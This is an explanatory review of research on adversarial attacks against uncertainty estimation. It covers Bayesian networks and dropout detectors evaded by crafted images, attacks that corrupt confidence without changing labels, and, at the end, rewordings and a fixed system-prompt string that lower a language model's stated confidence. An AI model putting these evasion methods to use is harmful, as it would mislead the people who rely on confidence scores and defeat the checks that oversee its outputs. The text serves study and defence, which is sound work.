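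Gal and Smith discuss a counterexample from Gilmer and colleagues, in which the data lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one per class. A network trained on 50 million points still mislabeled some points on the spheres, where data are dense. Gal and Smith reply that the network hadn't learned that rotating a point leaves its class unchanged. A network with this symmetry built in would need only one training point per sphere. But for photographs, nobody can list all the changes that leave the class unchanged.

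Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, some of which look for a statistical difference between clean and attacked pictures. One detector relied on a pattern in attacked MNIST digits that came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits but become slightly positive in attacked ones. The pattern was absent on CIFAR-10. Another detector compared the output of the network's last hidden layer with the outputs for training pictures that had the same label. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial example looked more typical of its wrong label than the original did of its own.

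These results are compatible because an attacked picture may lie off the manifold in pixel space while its features inside the network resemble those of ordinary pictures of the wrong class. A detector that relies on those features can't then identify the picture as unusual.

### How to approximate a Bayesian network

Bayesian training starts with a prior distribution over the weights w and updates it with the data D:

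p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

A Bayesian neural network samples its weights from the posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Nobody can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of possible weights like a ball rolling over a landscape in which better weights lie lower. Random pushes keep it moving, and the positions it visits serve as samples. With enough time, the samples follow the true posterior, so researchers call HMC the gold standard. In practice, it is limited to networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights.

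Variational inference approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it, such as an independent normal distribution for each weight. The usual measure of fit heavily penalizes the simpler distribution for including weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing weights that the posterior allows. The fitted distribution therefore tends to settle around one group of good weights and understate the uncertainty. A newer version, function-space variational inference, compares the functions that the weights produce instead of the weights.

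Monte Carlo dropout is a form of variational inference that needs little computation. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, running the same picture through the network 20 or 30 times and treating each pass as a different sampled network.

The networks in a deep ensemble start training from different random weights, so they may find different groups of good weights that a single dropout network would miss. Smith and Gal suggested combining the two methods, but warned that nothing guarantees that an ensemble matches the true posterior.

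Dirichlet or evidential models need only one network and one pass. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class, which acts as a count of evidence, and the probability of class k is αₖ divided by the total α₀. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). A common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the number of classes divided by α₀, is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. This separates a lack of evidence from strong evidence that the classes are equally likely, which mutual information can't do when all sampled networks agree. But the network has to output little evidence on unfamiliar inputs, and it can't learn where to do so from the training data alone.

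### Dropout as a detector

Feinman and colleagues (2017) used Monte Carlo dropout to detect attacks. They expected a clean picture to keep its label whichever units were off, and an adversarial example to change labels between passes. If pₗ is the set of probabilities from pass l, and there are L passes, their score is

U(x) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖pₗ‖² − ‖(1/L) Σₗ pₗ‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Two passes with outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, and two identical passes give 0. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is the leading term in an expansion of the mutual information. In the example, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

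Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector with 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, it caught 96% of adversarial examples from two weak attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits. When their own stronger attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught 75% of its adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

They then designed an attack against the detector. Their first attempt added the score U to the attack's objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures. For the second, they fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, which gave several ordinary networks. Without using U, they searched for one picture that all of these networks labeled as the same wrong class. If the sampled networks agree, the variance is low and the detector doesn't flag the picture. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

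The attack had to change the pictures more than before. The average ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice the changes, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. Attacks designed for the other nine detectors also evaded them, and Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken". However, a label with low dropout uncertainty could still be wrong.

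Other early reports were more optimistic. Rawat and colleagues (2017) found that four Bayesian methods detected adversarial examples well, but they tested only the single-step FGSM attack on MNIST, as *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Smith and Gal used larger photographs of cats and dogs and stronger, multi-step attacks. They mixed adversarial examples with clean and noisy pictures and measured the AUROC of each uncertainty score, where 0.5 is chance. Mutual information scored between 0.66 and 0.73 against the multi-step attacks. Entropy scored between 0.05 and 0.07, so the network was usually more certain about an adversarial example than about an unattacked picture. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty could help with detection, but didn't claim that dropout was a convincing defence, because white-box attacks still succeeded with changes that people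 couldn't see.

They also compressed MNIST digits into two numbers, as in the artificial dataset, and mapped the dropout network's uncertainty over the whole plane. The map had what they called holes, regions far from any training digit where the pictures were nonsense but the network was confident. Gal and Smith later searched a grid for such regions and, without using gradients, produced nonsense pictures that were classified with high confidence. HMC was uncertain at many of the same points, so those holes came from the dropout approximation. An ensemble of dropout networks was also uncertain in some of them.

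### Attacks that ask for low uncertainty

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty an explicit goal of the attack. For an input x, they looked for the smallest change δ that gives a wrong label and satisfies

confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The attack was against a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. Its uncertainty varies more smoothly than a Bayesian neural network's, which makes the search easier. The attack always produced a wrong label on five two-class tasks, which used spam emails, pairs of digits and pairs of clothing items. The classifier's confidence often ended slightly below the target level, at about 0.948.

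The low-uncertainty condition barely increased the size of the change. For the digits 3 and 8, the average change was 0.030 with the condition and 0.029 without it. On spam, the condition raised the average from 0.006 to 0.008.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to Bayesian neural networks that had not been used in the attack. These networks mislabeled many of the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, they were mostly uncertain when they mislabeled adversarial examples made against an ordinary network. A Bayesian network can therefore seem to recognize attacks if it is tested only on examples made against ordinary networks. However, the tasks were small, and the Gaussian process learned from only 750 examples.

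Dirichlet models and deep ensembles have received less attention. According to Feng and colleagues, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) attacked the labels that Dirichlet models assign and also broke the models' ability to recognize inputs unlike the training data. Zeng and colleagues (2022) broke deep ensembles' uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can target a Dirichlet model's uncertainty directly, because the total evidence α₀ is an output of the network and PGD can increase it.

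An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rises only if its members disagree. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The adversarial examples fooled the other network 98% of the time, but this required changes about two and a half times as large as those needed to fool a single network.

### Theorems about ideal networks

Two mathematical results appear to support the hope that Bayesian networks resist attacks. Gal and Smith prove that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They consider two classes and call a prediction confident if the probability of one class exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is now a small probability, such as 0.1, and not a distance. They make two main assumptions:

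- The network gives the right label with probability 1 to every training input, and to every version of it produced by changes that leave the class unchanged, such as small shifts.
- Around each of these inputs is a ball in which the network stays confident. Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information is greater than the entropy of the probabilities (ε, 1 − ε).

The proof shows that no input can have a wrong label with high confidence. Inside a ball, the network's output is continuous and stays close to the right answer, so the label doesn't change. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds the entropy of (ε, 1 − ε), and the total entropy is at least as large as the mutual information. For ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.325 nats. Two probabilities with a higher entropy than that must both lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the network isn't confident.

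Gal and Smith say they haven't proved that such a network exists. Their second assumption already assumes most of the conclusion, because it requires high uncertainty at every point where an attacker might search. Holes like those in dropout networks violate it. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, add that nobody knows how to check the conditions in practice, since this would require knowing all the symmetries of the data. The theorem also defines an adversarial example by a change in the network's prediction, so if an altered digit inside a ball looks like a different digit to people, the theorem doesn't count the unchanged prediction as an error.

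To approximate the ideal case, Gal and Smith trained a small network with HMC on their artificial digits. When each pixel could change by at most 0.2, a strong attack changed the labels of 32% of the pictures, and random noise of the same size changed 23%. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 97% and the noise 3%. However, each step of the attack followed the gradient of a single network drawn from the posterior. Feng and colleagues later criticised the evaluation of another Bayesian defence for taking gradients from one randomly drawn network, because the system's label depends on the average over many networks.

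The second result is that loss gradients can cancel when averaged over the posterior. Carbone and colleagues conjectured this in 2020, and Bortolussi and colleagues prove it. Suppose that an infinitely wide network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. For every such network, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If one network's loss rises at a rate of 3 in some direction off the manifold, the other's falls at the same rate, and the average is zero. The average over the whole posterior is also zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though it could easily fool each sampled network on its own.

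The proof assumes infinitely wide layers, unlimited data, zero loss and a flat data manifold. A trained network has finite layers and a finite training set, so its gradients aren't guaranteed to cancel. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only gradient-based attacks. A zero gradient at the clean input doesn't rule out a high loss elsewhere in the perturbation ball. Croce and Hein used their rescaled model to show in 2020 that vanishing gradients can make an easily fooled network look robust. The theorem is also about the loss, so it doesn't establish that uncertainty rises when the label is wrong.

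### Coding errors behind the positive results

Robustness appeared very high in the experiments that accompanied the theory, with an HMC network supposedly keeping 97.0% accuracy under PGD on MNIST. Feng and colleagues corrected the published code and repeated the tests with ε = 0.3. The table gives accuracy on attacked digits in percent.

| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
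| HMC | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

One error was to average the gradients of the sampled networks' losses. The system's label comes from the averaged probabilities, so the attack should use the gradient of the loss computed from those. Suppose there are two classes and ten sampled networks. On one altered picture, nine networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.0001. The average loss is 1.02, but the averaged probability is 0.81, so the label is still correct. On another picture, all ten networks give the correct class 0.45. The average loss is lower, at 0.80, but the label is wrong. An attack that maximizes the average loss would choose the first picture and so fail to change the label.

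The networks also had very large logits, which caused numerical problems and made the gradient zero for many pictures. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching for adversarial examples and then tested those examples on the original network.

Every codebase they examined also applied the softmax function twice by mistake. Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to them, but a Bayesian network outputs an average of probabilities that have already been through softmax. The second softmax turns probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) into (0.73, 0.27), and this smaller gap between the classes weakens the attack.

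Smith and Gal's code had the double softmax and two other problems. It left the network's normalization layers in training mode, so they used statistics from each batch of test pictures. Because the code processed clean, noisy and adversarial pictures separately, these statistics could reveal which group a picture came from. The code also clipped the noisy pictures' brightness values to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This made the noisy pictures nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty. The test counted these pictures as unattacked, so their low scores made the detector look better than it was.

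After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues found that the detector did no better than chance and that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack started with adversarial examples for the network without dropout and then lowered the uncertainty. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

They also re-examined a regularization method by Zhang and colleagues (2021), who had tested it using gradients from one randomly drawn network and a PGD step thousands of times larger than the perturbation ball. With normal settings, accuracy at ε = 0.16 was 4.22% instead of 11.38%.

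Feng and colleagues dispute that the experiments showed the effect predicted by the infinite-data theory in real networks, though they don't dispute the theory itself. Blaas (2021) had already compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and found no difference in robustness.

### Tests with half the pictures attacked

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and the two kinds of variational inference. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. HMC required too much computation for ResNet-18. The attacker had full access to the model and averaged over ten sampled networks at each of 40 PGD steps. The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

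None of the networks kept its accuracy. The HMC network fell from 99.26% on clean digits to 0.57% under PGD, and an ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6% for the Bayesian networks and about 5% for the ordinary one. The Bayesian networks had no clear advantage when the attack was limited to smaller changes either.

A wrong label might still be tolerable if the uncertainty were high. To test whether it was, Feng and colleagues made test sets that were half clean and half attacked. They ranked the pictures by total uncertainty, rejected the most uncertain first, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

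Suppose the network labels every clean picture correctly and every attacked picture incorrectly, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked pictures first, and accuracy reaches 100% when half the pictures are gone. The worst detector rejects all the clean pictures first, and accuracy falls to 0% at the same point. Feng and colleagues give the average accuracy over all rejection rates as 87.5% for the perfect detector, 50% for a random one and 12.5% for the worst. The 87.5% and 12.5% come from treating the accuracy curve as a straight line up to the halfway point, but it bends. With 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures, a perfect detector that has rejected 50 leaves 100 correct answers among 150, or 67% instead of 75%. The exact averages are 84.7% for the perfect detector and 15.3% for the worst.

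Their scores, in percent, were:

| Pictures | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational (weights) | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Variational (functions) | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational (weights) | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
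| FashionMNIST | Variational (functions) | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational (weights) | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational (functions) | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The FGSM column looks good partly because FGSM is a weak attack. The function-space network still labeled 42% of the attacked digits correctly, which is how it could score above the limit for a perfect detector. FGSM also didn't push the uncertainty of attacked pictures below that of clean ones.

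PGD was used only to change the label, yet ten of its eleven scores are below 50%. In those cases, rejecting the most uncertain pictures would have worked worse than rejecting pictures at random. This agrees with Smith and Gal's observation that attacks on the label also tend to lower the entropy. PGD+ takes 40 more steps to reduce uncertainty within the same perturbation ball, which lowered most scores further.

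The exception is HMC on MNIST, which scored 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+. This network mislabeled nearly every attacked digit, but its uncertainty was still a better guide than chance. Feng and colleagues say that all methods fail, which is fair for the labels but overstated for this score. The advantage didn't carry over to the slightly harder pictures in FashionMNIST, where HMC fell to 41.3% under PGD+.

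The models also made these errors with extremely high confidence. Feng and colleagues averaged the negative log probability of the correct class over the pictures that remained after rejection. For dropout on CIFAR-10, this average rose from 0.04 on clean data to 11.08 under PGD+, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.000015 for the correct class.

### When the input is certainly unfamiliar

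Another experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that the claimed distance of adversarial examples from the data does not explain these failures. They mixed pictures like those in the training set with pictures from a different dataset: clothing for a network trained on digits, and house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. None of the available classes was correct for the pictures from the other dataset, so a good system should have rejected them. Without an attack, the average accuracy was between 75% and 84%, close to the 84.7% limit.

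They then altered only the foreign pictures, using PGD to lower the network's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the scores for all three methods fell to about 15.3%, the lowest a detector can get. The networks rejected almost all the familiar pictures before the foreign ones. HMC scored 47% on MNIST and 45% on FashionMNIST, much better than the other methods but still below chance. The foreign pictures were chosen to be far from the training data, yet small changes made the networks certain about them. So the premise that a Bayesian model is uncertain away from its data fails for these networks when someone chooses the inputs.

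*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) supports this with a very small variational network (two hidden layers of ten units each). Before the attack, the network had low entropy on MNIST digits and higher entropy on pictures from another dataset, notMNIST. Attacking the digits to raise their entropy made the network nearly useless for telling the two datasets apart. Attacking the notMNIST pictures to lower their entropy also worked, but was harder.

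### Would a better posterior help?

Smith and Gal attributed dropout's weakness to its crude approximation and expected better uncertainty estimates to make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues' results partly support them. HMC, the method with the closest approximation, had the best scores in every PGD and PGD+ comparison that included it, but attacks changed its labels as easily as an ordinary network's.

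Later papers still disagree about how well Bayesian networks in general withstand adversarial attacks. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists them as "less sensitive" to these attacks than classical networks in a table of general properties. But in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), attacks on a Bayesian detector of AI-generated videos reduced its accuracy by 93.53% on average. Accuracy depends only on the labels, so this result doesn't show whether the detector's uncertainty rose. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks against a model of the attacker rather than relying on Bayesian inference alone, and includes PGD+ among its tests.

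The HMC network in Feng and colleagues' experiments had only about 100,000 weights. Running HMC on much larger networks would require a supercomputer, so nobody knows whether its small advantage on MNIST would grow or disappear at that scale.

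## Can an attacker corrupt the confidence without changing the label?

In the attacks on Bayesian networks, the attacker sought a wrong label and then lowered its uncertainty. An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the label. The label depends on which logit is largest, whereas the confidence depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a confidence of 0.67. Raising the first logit to 6 increases the confidence to 0.99, and lowering it to 1.01 reduces the confidence to 0.42, but the label is the same in all three cases. With K classes, the confidence can take any value from just above 1/K to almost 1 while the label stays the same.

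An input altered to corrupt only the confidence keeps its label, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and robust accuracy doesn't reflect the damage.

### Whom the attack harms

An overconfidence attack makes wrong labels look reliable, which can harm users who trust them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that counts crowds for the police and reports a margin of error. In bad weather the count may be far too low, but officers can tell from the wide margin that they shouldn't rely on it. If an attacker narrows the margin, officers may trust the wrong count, and people in the crowd may be hurt.

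An underconfidence attack makes correct labels look doubtful, which creates needless work for the people who review doubtful cases. Suppose software outlines tumours on 1,000 scans a day and normally refers 50 to a doctor because their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If an attacker pushes the other 950 over the threshold, the doctor has to check all 1,000, although the outlines are as good as before. The doctor may then stop using the system. In computer security terms, Ledda and colleagues class overconfidence attacks as a threat to integrity and underconfidence attacks as a threat to availability.

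Neither attack on its own requires the attacker to know which labels are correct. Raising the confidence of a correct label does little harm, so an attacker can raise confidence on every input. To do the most damage to the ranking of labels, the attacker must combine both attacks, which requires knowing or guessing which labels are wrong.

### Reversing the order of right and wrong labels

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which lowers the classifier's confidence when its label is correct and raises it when the label is wrong. ACE computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input and takes one step in the chosen direction. If the step changes the label, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, ACE leaves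 the picture unaltered.

They tested ACE on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and measured the damage with AURC, the average error rate as a system answers more and more inputs in order of confidence. The worst possible order answers every mislabeled input first. If e is the share of mislabeled inputs, the error rate is then 1 until the system has answered a share e, and e/c when it has answered a larger share c. The area under this curve is

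e + e · ln(1/e)

A random order gives an AURC of about e. The table shows the white-box results for ε = 0.005 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which is about 1.3 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The last column gives the formula's value for each network's error rate.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | AURC before | AURC after | Worst possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 0.069 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
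| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 0.067 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 0.081 | 0.572 | 0.617 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 0.090 | 0.625 | 0.638 |

The AURC became 7.0 times worse for MobileNetV2 and 8.0 times worse for EfficientNetB0. For all five networks, the attack left the ranking of labels by confidence close to the worst possible order and much worse than a random one. Of the 20% of labels in which EfficientNetB0 was most confident, almost all were wrong.

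Because ACE halves its step when a label changes, the average step for MobileNetV2 was only 0.0019, or about half a brightness level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the picture could erase many of the attack's changes. The white-box figures therefore apply most directly to an attacker who can alter the numbers that enter the network.

In the black-box test, the attacker saw only the target's labels and computed gradients on ten other ResNet50 networks. With ε = 0.005, the AURC rose from 0.070 to 0.437 for a ResNet50 target but only from 0.069 to 0.185 for EfficientNetB0. Ranking EfficientNetB0's predictions at random would have given an AURC of about 0.22, so its confidence was still slightly useful. With ε = 0.05, its AURC reached 0.301, worse than random.

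Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that an attacker may not know the correct labels. They suggest that the attacker could use another accurate classifier as a guide, or ignore the correct labels and favour one label. Their example is a company that lends only to the applicants its model most confidently predicts will repay. An attacker could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject". The model's accuracy wouldn't change, so monitoring it wouldn't reveal the attack.

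### Four attacks on calibration

AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A user who reads a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right also needs the values to be accurate. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, designed four attacks on those values, all of which keep the label:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up.
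- The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong labels and lowers it on correct ones, as ACE does.
- The random confidence attack draws a target at random for each input and moves the confidence towards it.

They derive a limit on the damage that the maximum miscalibration attack can do to the expected calibration error (ECE). Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. At worst, every wrong label has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, which contributes 1 − q. Every correct label has a confidence of 1/K and an accuracy of 1, which contributes q(1 − 1/K). Together they give

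ECE ≤ 1 − q/K

For 100 classes and an accuracy of 88.1%, the limit is 0.99.

The next table shows black-box results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A modified Square Attack was run against two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT. The attacks did not change accuracy, which stayed at 88.1% for ResNet-50 and 93.5% for ViT.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: average confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: average confidence |
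|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The attacks also worked on German traffic signs, where the maximum miscalibration attack raised ResNet-50's ECE from 0.019 to 0.419. Half of those attacks needed about 100 queries or fewer.

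ECE is a poor measure of the overconfidence attack. It stays low in the table because most labels are correct, and high confidence suits those. The attack even improved ViT's ECE, because ViT had been less confident than its accuracy justified. But ResNet-50 mislabels 11.9% of the pictures, and an average confidence of 0.996 over all pictures is possible only if the mislabeled ones average at least 0.96. A user who relied on low confidence to catch errors would have almost no warnings left.

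Obadinma and colleagues also found that confidence is easier to lower than to raise. When ResNet-50's confidence in its label for a picture was about 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it to 0.99 took 36.5. The softmax formula helps explain this. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 requires reducing the gap by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires increasing the gap by 2.4. An attacker who lowers confidence to flood reviewers therefore has an easier task than one who raises it, at least when the classifier is already confident.

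### Do ensembles, dropout or a trained rejector resist?

Averaging over several networks helps mainly against the smallest changes. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ResNet50 networks with full access and ε = 0.0005, the AURC rose to 0.269 for a single network and 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. With ε = 0.005, it reached 0.555 and 0.511 respectively.

An attacker didn't need to imitate the randomness of Monte Carlo dropout. On MobileNetV2, attacking the predictive entropy of 30 passes raised the AURC from 0.094 to 0.588, while attacking the softmax confidence of one ordinary pass raised it to 0.623. The softmax attack was also more damaging when the system used the variance between passes instead of the entropy.

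SelectiveNet has an extra output trained to decide which inputs to reject. In a version built on VGG16 for CIFAR-10, 0.67% of the accepted labels were wrong before the ACE attack. This rose to 7.72% when ACE targeted the extra output and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax confidence.

Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. Their most effective one on CIFAR-10 raised the average probability of the class that was already most likely, which made all the sampled networks agree. With ε = 8/255, the variance between networks fell to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five and 10⁻⁴ for dropout, while accuracy didn't fall. They concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tried, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks.

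The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and measured how far the uncertainty fell on clean test pictures. If an attack divides the variance of every picture by the same number, the pictures keep their order and the AURC doesn't change. But a system with a fixed threshold would accept all of them.

They also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a photograph. Without an attack, their network was uncertain along the edges of objects and where it had missed an object, which is where it made mistakes. Minimizing the variance lowered the epistemic uncertainty overall, but less so at the edges, where the label has to change abruptly. A second attack pushed every pixel towards the most common label, usually "background", and removed the uncertainty almost everywhere. It did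 this partly by erasing the object from the predicted map, so it changed the labels too. They showed these results on two photographs and didn't report error rates over a whole dataset.

### Pictures that belong to none of the classes

When a picture belongs to none of the classes a network has learned, an attacker can cause an error just by raising the network's confidence, without knowing the picture's true class. Feng and colleagues exploited this in their attack on Bayesian networks.

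*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) tested an ensemble and three methods that need only one network. DUQ measures how close an input's features are to a stored centre for each class. DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. The attack used PGD to raise the system's confidence in whatever label it had chosen, and the system rejected any picture with confidence below 0.9. The table gives the percentage of foreign pictures rejected.

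| Method | Letters shown to a digit classifier: clean | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier: clean | Attacked, ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| DUE | 69 | 1 | 95 | 81 |
| SNGP | 80 | 17 | 90 | 2 |
| Ensemble | 44 | 26 | 53 | 43 |

No method was robust on both datasets. DUE rejected most attacked house numbers but almost no attacked letters. DUQ's rejection rate on house numbers fell to 4% when Zeng and colleagues increased ε to 0.063.

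The ensemble's smaller losses are not good evidence that it is safer, because Zeng and colleagues attacked it with a single step and the other methods with ten. With larger ε, the single step made the ensemble reject more house numbers than before, which suggests that the step overshot. In Ledda and colleagues' test, a stronger attack on CIFAR-100 pictures made an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 reject CIFAR-10 pictures before the CIFAR-100 ones.

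### Detecting and repairing the damage

Detectors built to recognize altered inputs caught these attacks less reliably than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense had an AUROC of 1.00 for the ordinary Square Attack, 0.72 for the maximum miscalibration version and 0.52, close to chance, for the overconfidence version. The AUROC of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, fell less, from 1.00 on the ordinary attack to 0.89 and 0.78 on the other two. But SpectralDefense still scored 0.99 on traffic signs when the maximum miscalibration attack used PGD.

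Ordinary recalibration gave almost no protection. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on clean data. With it, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.034 on clean CIFAR-100 images and 0.643 under the maximum miscalibration attack. The team's own compression scaling was the best defence overall, with an ECE of 0.218 under attack. It moves low confidence values into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier's label is usually right.

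The lower ECE doesn't establish that compression scaling restores higher confidence for right labels than for wrong ones, which selective prediction requires. A classifier that reports its average accuracy as its confidence for every picture also has a low ECE, and raising low confidence values moves a classifier in that direction.

Adversarial training had mixed results. In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests, an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 had about half the AURC of the ordinary model at ε = 0.0005 (0.145 against 0.292), but its AURC was slightly worse at ε = 0.005 (0.570 against 0.553). In Obadinma and colleagues' tests, three leading robust models had an ECE between 0.21 and 0.25 under attack, but their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 before the attack, and they labeled at most 69% of clean images correctly.

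### What confidence means for a language model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. Researchers obtain a confidence from such a model in three main ways:

- They combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- They ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often the answers agree.
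- They ask the model to write down a percentage after its answer.

Reading the model's stated percentage requires no access to its internals, so the percentage is available even from the most closed commercial systems. But it is generated text, just like the answer. In an image classifier, lowering the top class's probability far enough always changes the label. A stated percentage has no such link to the answer, so either can change without the other.

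Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested the confidence that models state in their answers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now several generations old, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The questions came from medical exams (MedMCQA), a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). The models gave a confidence percentage immediately, after reasoning, or after rating each step, or they answered several times and the researchers averaged the percentages.

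The attacks reworded the question in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and their only goal was to lower the stated confidence. The averages below cover both main models, all three question sets and all four ways of asking.

| Change to the question | Questions on which confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
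| Selected synonyms | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random synonyms, swaps and deletions | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

Over all questions, including those where the attack failed, confidence fell by an average of 5.8 and 7.6 points. In the worst cases, the average confidence fell by up to 30%. Another attack added a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Such a string can lower the confidence on later questions from users who have done nothing unusual.

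Many answers changed too, so these figures combine drops in confidence where the answer changed with drops where it stayed the same. If a new wording turns a correct answer into a wrong one, confidence should fall, but it sometimes fell far too little. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering TruthfulQA questions, typing errors changed all of its originally correct answers, but its average stated confidence fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%.

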